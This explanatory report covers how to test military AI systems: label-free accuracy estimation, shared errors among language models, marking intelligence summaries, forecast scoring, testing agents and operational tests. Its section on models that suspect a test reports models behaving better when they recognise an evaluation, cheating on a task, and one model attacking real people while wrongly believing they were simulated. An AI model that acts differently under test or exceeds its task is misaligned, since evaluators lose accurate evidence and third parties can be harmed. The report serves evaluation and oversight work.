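| Rater 3 | 75% | 75% | 72% |

The formula overestimates the accuracy of the two raters that share mistakes and underestimates the accuracy of the one with independent errors. If rater 2 made every mistake that rater 1 makes, they would agree 90 percent of the time and the formula would give rater 1 an accuracy of 102 percent. That impossible result would alert the testers, but moderate sharing inflates the estimates without pushing them above 100 percent.

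A fourth rater helps reveal shared errors, because four raters have six agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies. If no set of four accuracies fits all six rates, some of the raters are probably sharing errors. But if the same decoys fool all four, the rates may still fit perfectly, and the formula then measures how well each rater recognises things that look like launchers, rather than real launchers.

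The best-known method of this kind is Dawid–Skene, which two statisticians published in 1979. As described in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (Jung and Lease, 2012), it estimates each rater's error rates from a provisional set of answers, uses those rates to weight the votes and produce better answers, and repeats until the results settle. It allows different error rates for positive and negative cases. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) calculates the error rates more directly and also estimates the base rate. The paper proves that its method converges on the right answer as the data grow if the raters' errors are independent and most raters are better than chance.

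*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical rules. If one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one is wrong. On two datasets with such rules, the paper's accuracy estimates were 34 and 38 percent closer to the truth than those of the best competing method. On a third dataset, which had no such rules, the Dawid–Skene estimates were about 15 times as far from the truth as estimates based on a simple majority vote. On a fourth, the Dawid–Skene estimates were somewhat closer to the truth than the majority-vote estimates.

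These methods can work well. Jung and Lease scored ten classifiers from different teams without expert labels, and on three of four measures the results correlated strongly with scores based on expert judgments. But shared errors do much more damage when positives are rare. In Case A, two independent models at the loose setting would both flag about 810 of the 1,000 important images and, by chance, about 100 unimportant ones. If half of their false alarms were on the same images, perhaps because of the same cloud shadows, they would both flag about 5,000 unimportant ones, and most of the images they agreed to flag would be mistakes.

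### How often language models share mistakes

In the three-rater example, the errors of raters 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.25. Language models often do worse. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

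effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

By this measure, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Dawid–Skene and other ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and people often disagree about these sentences.

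Legal questions with set answers show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

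Models from different companies also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three leading companies on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Some of that correlation arises because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough. Still, an agency shouldn't treat three models that predict the same coup as three independent warnings.

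Buying the second model from a different company may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. In one set of tests, based on the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. How often two models make the same mistake also depends on each model's error rate, so a more accurate second model can be a better choice than a more different one.

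Gorbett and colleagues also work out how much shared error testers can prove without labels. They ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have shared an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, testers without labels can't distinguish them from two models that are right. The share of cases in which both models contradict themselves is therefore the highest minimum for shared error that testers can prove from the answers alone. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions in their written answers exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both had accepted.

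A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. On 77 percent of the questions, at least 80 percent of its answers were the same, and the most common answer was wrong on 48 percent of those questions. If the Case B assistant gives the same judgment in ten drafts, an analyst learns that the judgment is stable, but little about whether it is correct.

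Raters that use different kinds of evidence, such as an image model and a list of sites from intercepted messages, are more likely to be independent. A painted decoy looks real in an image but doesn't change the intercepted messages, although a careful adversary might also send false ones.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An agency with only one model can try to estimate the model's accuracy on new images from its average confidence. This works only if the model is well calibrated, and models are often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data. Zang, Lin and colleagues show in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) that average confidence tends to overstate a radar detector's accuracy when background echoes change.

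Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a more reliable method. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of its labelled test images. Testers find the threshold that the model's confidence falls below on 10 percent of those images, say 0.70. If its confidence falls below 0.70 on 18 percent of the images from a new region, they estimate that it is right on 82 percent of them. On standard image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method would still miss the error if the model confidently labelled a new decoy as a launcher.

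Zang and colleagues compare the detector's outputs with the mix of targets and background in its training data. They report better estimates than rival methods on real radar recordings. But if the detector correctly reported the arrival of an enemy fleet, its outputs would also differ from that mix, and the method could wrongly flag this as a fault.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of change. Labelled old data and unlabelled new data can be consistent with several different accuracies on the new data, so choosing between them requires an assumption about what changed. A common assumption, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is that the mix of inputs changes while the link between an input and its correct answer stays the same. That assumption fails when an adversary sets out decoys, because they change the link.

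Suppose that in Case A the number of flags rises from 10,890 one month to 11,780 the next. The adversary may have moved real launchers into the open, doubling the number of important images to 2,000. Precision would then be 15.3 percent. Or it may have set out perfect dummies, which appear in 1,000 images and produce 900 false alarms. Precision would then be 7.6 percent. The images and the model's scores could be identical either way, so the agency needs other evidence, such as photographs taken on the ground, to find out which of the new launchers are real.

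## Testing written assessments, forecasts and agents

A Case B summary can pass every consistency check and still be bad intelligence work. Testers can judge an AI system's drafts by the same standard US intelligence agencies use for their own analysts' reports, *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued it.

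The National Intelligence University notes that the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the Iraq War, used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, that estimate and the 9/11 attacks led Congress to require that someone check whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly.

The directive asks for objectivity, independence from politics, timeliness, use of all available sources, and nine "tradecraft" standards. The nine convert easily into a scoring sheet:

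| Tradecraft standard | What the marker checks in a Case B draft |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Does the draft describe each source's access, age and reliability correctly? |
| 2. Uncertainty | Does each main judgment come with a likelihood and the reasons for doubt? |
| 3. Facts and judgments | Can a reader tell facts, assumptions and judgments apart? |
| 4. Alternatives | Does the draft weigh other explanations that fit the evidence? |
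| 5. Relevance | Does it explain what the judgment means for the reader? |
| 6. Argument | Do the facts support the judgment, and does the draft mention those that don't? |
| 7. Change | Does it explain any change from earlier reports? |
| 8. Accuracy | Is the judgment clear enough to check, and was it right? |
| 9. Visuals | Does the draft use a map or table where one would help? |

Only the second half of row 8 requires ground truth. ODNI also gives agencies its own rating criteria, but *the odni rating scale issues abound*, a 2019 critique of them, found no sign that the document describing the scale was public. Outside testers therefore have to write their own criteria.

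The directive assigns a probability range to each likelihood term. "Almost no chance" means 1 to 5 percent, "very unlikely" 5 to 20, "unlikely" 20 to 45, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. The directive bars writers from putting a likelihood in the same sentence as a confidence level such as "high confidence". Likelihood describes the event, and confidence describes the basis for the judgment. For example, someone who has examined a coin can have high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads.

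### Marking one draft

Suppose the folder contains four reports about an invented country, Varland:

- Report A: satellite images from 3 March show 40 trucks at a depot in Tarn, near the border.
- Report B: in an intercepted call on 5 March, an officer says that fuel must reach Tarn before 10 March.
- Report C: a source who has never met the president heard from a colleague that he has ordered an attack.
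- Report D: Varland's army announces its yearly exercise at Tarn, starting on 10 March.

The assistant drafts this summary:

1. Satellite images show 60 trucks at the Tarn depot.
2. An officer said on 5 March that fuel must reach Tarn before 10 March.
3. A well-placed source reports that the president has ordered an attack.
4. Tarn has been the army's main northern depot since 2019.
5. There is no peaceful explanation for the fuel deliveries.
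6. We have high confidence that Varland will very likely attack this month.

The marker first traces each sentence to the folder.

| Sentence | What the folder contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report A counts 40 trucks | Contradicted |
| 2 | Report B | Supported |
| 3 | Report C is second-hand | Source misdescribed |
| 4 | Nothing | Unsupported |
| 5 | Report D gives a peaceful explanation | Contradicted |
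| 6 | A judgment, so no single source | Go to rows 2 to 6 of the sheet |

Sentence 4 may be true, and the model may have picked it up in training, but an analyst can't check it against anything in the folder. Sentence 5 presents an assumption as fact. Sentence 6 mixes confidence with likelihood and gives no reasons for doubt. The draft therefore fails rows 1 to 4 and row 6. It also fails row 5 because it never explains what an attack would mean for its reader. It meets the first half of row 8, since "very likely" and "this month" are clear enough to check in April.

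Tracing finds claims that the assistant made up, but not facts that it left out. To catch omissions, an expert should list the most important facts in the folder before seeing the draft, then check how many appear in it. Report D would be near the top of that list. In the terms used for Case A, tracing measures something like precision, and checking the draft against the list measures something like recall.

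A better draft might conclude that Varland is unlikely to attack this month, then say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the only report of an order is second-hand and the exercise would also explain the fuel. If Varland attacked anyway, the bad draft would turn out to be right and the better one wrong. Good marks on the sheet are worth having because they measure the quality of the reasoning, but agencies still need to compare judgments with outcomes when they can.

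Adding up the nine marks would be a mistake, because a good map doesn't make up for an invented presidential order. It is safer to set a minimum mark for each row and fail any draft that contradicts its sources on an important point.

### Telling readers what the AI contributed

The directive covers uncertainty about sources and judgments, but using AI adds further uncertainty. Suppose a Case B draft includes the sentence "imagery shows a launcher", and the only evidence is a Case A flag that no analyst has opened. Only 8.3 percent of those flags are correct. The sentence matches its source, so a marker who only traced claims would pass it. The scoring sheet therefore needs a tenth row, on whether the draft states which evidence came from an AI system and how often that system is wrong.

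*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to convey this kind of uncertainty to senior British officials. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers held interviews and focus groups, and ran a tabletop exercise in which senior officials responded to AI-derived intelligence.

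Officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes. They were also more willing to trust an AI finding when a source that didn't rely on AI supported it. Their technical knowledge varied greatly. Hughes and colleagues recommend keeping the assessment itself readable for anyone and making details of the system's performance available on request. They also recommend standard wording for AI's limitations and optional expert briefings just before major decisions that rely on AI.

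They leave the intelligence body that produces the assessment responsible for evaluating error rates, which seems right, since a minister can't be expected to recalculate precision. But the study is mainly evidence about what makes officials trust an assessment. To learn whether the extra information improves their decisions, an agency would need a separate test, such as giving two groups of officials the same evidence but showing only one group the error rates.

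### Checking a model judge against experts

A model judge can apply the scoring sheet too, but testers must first learn which rows it marks well. Two experts should mark a random sample of drafts separately and settle their disagreements. The judge then marks the same drafts without seeing the experts' marks. Suppose the results for three rows are as follows, with agreement measured by kappa.

| Row | Between the two experts | Between the judge and the settled mark |
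|---|---|---|
| Sources | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Uncertainty | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Alternatives | 0.60 | 0.25 |

This judge is useful for the first two rows, but experts will have to keep marking alternatives themselves. It may give credit to any draft that includes the word "alternatively", however weak the alternative.

Testers also need to know what kind of mistake the judge makes. In the earlier sample of 200 drafts, the judge passed 41 percent of those the experts failed, with an interval from 30 to 54 percent. An agency that sent analysts only the drafts the judge passed would let through about two in five of the bad ones. Correcting the judge's average with expert marks, as described earlier, gives a better estimate of how many drafts are bad but doesn't show which ones.

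The evidence on judges is mixed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of judges that mark an AI system's recorded actions. On software tasks, judges that gathered their own evidence were nearly as reliable as human markers. But in the first benchmark to compare such judges with expert marks, none did well on every type of task. Judges also changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the marking instructions without changing the meaning. In another study, rewriting a system's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false positive rate by up to 90 percent.

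These findings suggest some simple tests of the judge. Testers can take a draft that experts passed, change "40 trucks" to "60 trucks", and see whether the judge now fails it. They can reword the marking instructions and count how many verdicts change. They can also add two confident but empty paragraphs, which should not raise the mark. If the judge compares two drafts, testers can swap their order and see whether the verdict changes.

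Richard and colleagues conclude that judges suit exploration and triage better than certification. That fits the Case B figures. A judge that misses 41 percent of bad drafts can still help experts decide which to read first, but its approval is poor evidence that a draft is safe to send.

### Scoring forecasts

Some judgments in a Case B draft are forecasts, which an agency can eventually compare with events. The usual measure is the Brier score:

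Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

As before, the outcome counts as 1 or 0, and lower scores are better. Suppose the assistant made five forecasts:

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile test by June | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Ceasefire lasts the year | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Border closes | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Defence minister leaves office | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
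| Troops leave the capital | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 0.91, so the Brier score is 0.182. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects to score 0.21 by stating 70 percent, 0.25 by hedging at 50 percent and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

A forecasting score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. If only 5 percent of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 5 percent every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events. An assistant that scores 0.040 on the same set does only 16 percent better. Agencies should therefore report the score of a simple rule like this one alongside the assistant's, and compare people and machines only on the same questions, with forecasts made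 at the same time.

Verbal likelihoods are also hard to score. "Unlikely" covers anything from 20 to 45 percent, and if the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 20 percent gets a Brier score of 0.04, while one of 45 percent gets 0.20. The assistant should record a number for each forecast, even if the published draft contains only the words.

#### How human analysts do

David Mandel and Alan Barnes provide a useful human comparison in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), which checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts gave well-calibrated probabilities and were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Senior analysts were better at this than junior ones.

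The Canadian forecasts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more to policymakers. An agency can partly correct this afterwards by adjusting the probabilities. Suppose events that analysts call 80 percent likely happen 95 percent of the time. Those forecasts score 0.070 on average, and replacing each 80 with 95 would improve that to 0.0475. Mandel and Barnes found that adjusting the Canadian forecasts this way removed much of the underconfidence.

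So an AI forecaster has to beat a fairly high standard to be worth using in place of analysts. But the study covers only forecasts clear enough to score, and analysts partly choose what to forecast. Their record might be worse on questions someone else picked.

#### How AI forecasters do

ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI models and people the same kinds of questions. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute extrapolated from past progress that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

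Models have improved a great deal since then, but evidence on any new one accumulates slowly. A model released in November 2026 has had only weeks for its forecasts to resolve (for the answers to become known). Establishing a small difference between forecasters also takes many questions. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' scores averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. It would take about 220 independent questions for the 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference to exclude zero. By the time an agency has that many answers about political events a year ahead, the developer may have replaced the model twice.

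Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far is misleading. Suppose the assistant gives each of 100 governments a 20 percent chance of falling by December, and 20 do fall, ten of them by June. A question resolves "yes" as soon as its government falls but can't resolve "no" until December. A tester who scores the resolved questions in June therefore sees only the ten governments that fell, and the 20 percent forecasts look too low even though they match the final result.

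| Forecaster | Score in June, resolved questions only | Score in December, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Says 20% for every government | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Says 90% for every government | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The alarmist has the better score in June but turns out to be far worse. The tester can avoid this misleading result by grouping questions that share a deadline and scoring each group only after its deadline has passed.

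Forecasting questions that get answers aren't typical of intelligence work, and waiting longer doesn't fix that. Election results and market prices become public, but a question about a secret weapons programme may never be resolved. An AI model also has much more published material to read about an election than about a secret programme, so a good record on public questions may not carry over to secret ones. The agency should keep its own list of forecasts and report what share of them resolved, because the score covers only those.

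### Strategic advice

Advice can't be given a Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, because nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out. CSIS suggests testing AI systems that give advice as one would test a junior staff officer, on how well they interpret a commander's intent and handle ambiguity. It also recommends checking them for built-in tendencies, such as being too aggressive.

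CSIS released its Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark in early 2025. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, international cooperation and alliances, and the researchers tested seven language models on them. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 model gave significantly more escalatory recommendations than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All seven also varied their advice by country, often recommending less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

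Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer today. The design is still valuable because every model faced the same scenarios, so differences in their advice came from the models. An agency could learn from such a test that switching models would make the advice its staff receive more aggressive, even if both models do equally well on general knowledge.

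Measuring models' tendencies doesn't show which one gives better advice. Suppose one model picks the escalatory option in 60 of 100 scenarios and another in 40. The first is the better adviser if a firm response would have deterred the adversary in most of those scenarios, but the second is better if it would have started a war. Historians still disagree about which effect a firm response would have had in past crises, even when everyone knows how those crises ended.

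The differences between countries are also hard to interpret, because the United States and China have different allies and forces, and good advice might reflect that. A tester who suspects bias can write a scenario about two fictional countries, specify their forces and treaties, then replace only the names with real ones. If the advice changes, the model is reacting to something other than the facts in the scenario.

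Putting the same scenarios to a few dozen experienced planners would help. If the planners chose the escalatory option 35 percent of the time and the model chose it 60 percent of the time, officials would have to decide whether they wanted advice that much more aggressive than their own staff's. The planners may be wrong too, but officials would at least know how the model's choices differed from their staff's.

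### Agents

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as databases and often keeping a memory of its work. Suppose the agency upgrades the assistant in Case B so that, instead of being given a folder, it searches several databases, decides what to read next, sends documents to other agents for translation, and then writes the summary.

Armed forces are already buying such systems. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues ask whether existing test methods are good enough to keep such promises. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each one assumes about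 the system under test. They found eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents.

| Testers assume that | Agents weaken this because |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that testers can sample | They build their own plans, and similar-looking actions can have very different effects |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | They choose which sources to consult as they work |
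| The system's connections are fixed | They can gain tools, databases or other agents after certification |
| Repeated trials sample a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | Their memory can change their behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | They reorder priorities as the situation changes |
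| Tests of the parts predict the whole | One agent's free text becomes another agent's input |
| A person can supervise the system | They act fast and delegate, leaving less time to understand and intervene |

One of the review's examples shows how test evidence goes out of date. An agent keeps track of ships at sea and passes that information from one watch to the next. It doesn't mark which entries are actual sightings and which are its own inferences, so the new officer can't tell them apart. The stored information also affects the agent's later behaviour, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has changed the software.

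An agent's objective is similarly difficult to test because the same output can result from sound reasoning or from a mistake. An agent may move a unit down its list of priorities because new intelligence has arrived, or because it has misread the commander's intent.

Richard and colleagues derived most of this from how agents work and ran no experiments. They also read only public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. The argument is still convincing for memory and changing tools, because in both cases the fielded system plainly differs from the tested one. How much each assumption fails in practice will depend on the agent.

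#### Why the whole sequence matters

Marking only the final summary would miss many of the ways the upgraded assistant can fail. It might write an accurate summary after searching a database it had no permission to use or sending a sensitive question to an outside service. It might also reach the right answer by luck, because it misread two reports in opposite directions and the errors cancelled out.

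Long tasks also give errors more chances to build up. If each step is right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, an agent will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 67 percent of the time. Agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, so they can end up with the right result more often than that. But one early mistake can also distort every later step, and then the errors are no longer independent.

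Testers therefore need a record of every search, tool use and message, and rules for judging it. Some rules concern order, such as requiring the agent to check a source's reliability before citing it. Software can check these rules on every run, even though the wording of the summary changes each time. Other failures take an expert to recognize. In another example from the review, an agent proposes moving two military units. One move shifts a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who sorted actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might check only the harmless one.

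Groups of agents need their own tests because models that pass individually can still fail when combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user got unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The user deliberately exploited the combination, so the figure doesn't predict how often a military system would fail.

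#### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence doesn't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature:

- *The agent works within a stated role.* For Case B, this might be summarising reports from three named databases for trained analysts. Testers can then sample conditions within that role, much as developers of self-driving cars test across stated types of road and weather. War is harder to divide up this way, partly because an adversary will look for conditions that nobody listed.

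- *Testers can recognise a bad sequence of actions even if the final answer looks acceptable.* This depends on good records and on rules like those above. No set of rules covers all open-ended reasoning.

- *Software blocks certain actions before they happen.* A separate program could stop the assistant from sending anything outside the agency without approval. Testers then have to show that the block works, which is much easier than predicting everything the agent might try. The rule has to be precise, so this suits "send nothing outside" better than "respect the commander's intent".

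- *Results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount.* Testers measure this by repeating each task with the same software, tools and starting memory.

Averages can hide a lot of that variation. Suppose the assistant tries 50 tasks ten times each and succeeds on 400 of the 500 runs. It might succeed eight times out of ten on every task, or always succeed on 40 tasks and always fail on the other ten. In the second case, the agency can avoid using it for those ten tasks, but in the first, any run might go wrong.

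Repeating tests also helps agencies avoid mistaking chance for improvement. Richard and colleagues cite research in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. An agency that tested such a design once and saw it do better could have bought it because of a chance result.

When an agent's behaviour changes, testers can look for the cause by recording everything it received during a run and replaying the run with one item altered. Changing only the contents of its memory, for example, shows whether the memory was responsible. But a replay covers only what the testers recorded. Richard and colleagues leave the question of how well people can supervise these agents to studies with human operators.

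### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests rely on a system behaving in a test much as it will in use. That is becoming harder to assume, because recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, or researchers find signs of this idea in the models' internal activity.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

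Counting how often a model says that it may be in a test can understate how often it recognizes one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes AISI tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is less consistent. Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and fell when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they tended to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut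 Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. A model that wrongly guesses what a test measures may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

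Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The more worrying case is a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Suppose an agency initially believes there is a 10 percent chance that an agent would misbehave in real use, and that a sound agent passes the test 95 percent of the time. If a bad agent passes only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the agent is bad to 2.3 percent. If a bad agent can recognise the test and so passes 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.5 percent.

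Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. This advice seems especially sound for military systems, since an agent that mistakes a real network for an exercise could do serious damage.

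Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, including typing errors and irrelevant messages. They can also run the same task with and without a line announcing a test, as peralice did, and with different descriptions of its purpose. If the agent's behaviour changes, the test result depends on what the agent takes the situation to be. If it doesn't, the agent may have recognised the test without the announcement, so the agency also needs to compare its test results with what the system does in real use. Until it can make that comparison, 299 drafts without an invented source support a failure rate below 1 percent only for drafts the assistant writes under test.

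## Testing with real operators, changed conditions and an adversary

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the US Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI, in which the intended users work with the system. Testers must evaluate the model together with the equipment around it and the people using it.

The manual suits Case A but doesn't cover Case B, because it doesn't apply to generative AI (AI that produces text or images). The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental tests leaves the emerging problems of generative AI to later editions. Another of the department's guidebooks, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), excludes decision aids that don't physically act. Testers of Case B can borrow the general approach from these documents but will have to work out many of the details themselves.

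### Planning the test

Testers first choose mission tasks. In Case A, one task might be to find mobile launchers in a stated region and report each one to a commander within 20 minutes. If a correct flag waits an hour in the queue, the task fails, even though a test of the model alone would count the flag as a success.

They then recruit people typical of those who will use the system. For Case A, these are ordinary analysts, including new ones and those on the night shift, with the same training and instructions that everyone else will get. If the developer's engineers sit beside them and explain odd results, the test measures the performance of a team that the agency won't have in practice.

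Next, testers list the conditions that could affect the result. Four types of ground, three kinds of weather or light, two sensor angles and three states of the network make 72 combinations, which is probably too many to test with real analysts. The manual mentions combinatorial testing, which covers interactions between conditions systematically. One version covers every pair of conditions at least once, and here it needs only 12 combinations:

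| | Clear | Haze | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Desert** | Overhead, full network | Slanting, slow network | Overhead, no network |
| **Forest** | Slanting, slow network | Overhead, no network | Slanting, full network |
| **Snow** | Slanting, no network | Overhead, full network | Overhead, slow network |
| **Coast** | Slanting, full network | Overhead, slow network | Slanting, no network |

Suppose each combination includes 50 important images and the team finds 45 of them. Recall for each combination is then 90 percent, with an interval from 79 to 96 percent. Each type of ground appears in three combinations, so testers can pool 150 images to estimate recall in snow, which narrows the interval to 84 to 94 percent.

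This design can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. The analysts see snow in low light only from overhead, so a model that fails on slanting views of snow in low light would pass. The manual bases the amount of testing on the risk to the mission, and testers should add any combination in which a failure would be especially serious. If a combination is too rare or dangerous to stage, they can have real analysts work with simulated equipment and forces.

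The manual's measures for human-machine teams include response time, workload, whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Testers can measure the last of these by breaking the system on purpose. For example, they might feed the model yesterday's images and time how long the analysts take to notice. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense admits that its measures for these teams are not yet comprehensive or mature, so testers should expect to develop some of their own.

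The manual also separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first, adjust it with the second, and share the third with testers. Testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, away from the developers. This set should resemble real operations and include faulty inputs and examples unlike the training data. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real environment.

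### Performance lost outside test conditions

An Air Force experiment described in 2021 was an early warning that AI can fail when conditions change. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official, said an experimental target recognition program first received data from a sensor used to search for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. It then received data from a different sensor used to search for several missiles from almost directly above. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 percent.

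Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. Tests arranged in a grid like the one above would vary them separately. The misplaced confidence matters as much as the low accuracy, because an agency that ignored every answer below 80 percent confidence might still have acted on most of the errors.

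Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps (*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*). Bloomberg put the system's accuracy in snow at about 30 percent. Maven's training data came largely from deserts.

These percentages don't include a false alarm rate, and a fair comparison in snow would also need the analysts' accuracy there, since snow makes tanks harder for people to see too. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline. The 84 percent figure is best read as a result from one set of tests.

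Manson has since reported that accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were unfamiliar. In Ukraine, she reported, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent, and the algorithms could not tell working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. She said the scores began to recover, but not by how much, after the companies retrained their algorithms on new images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv.

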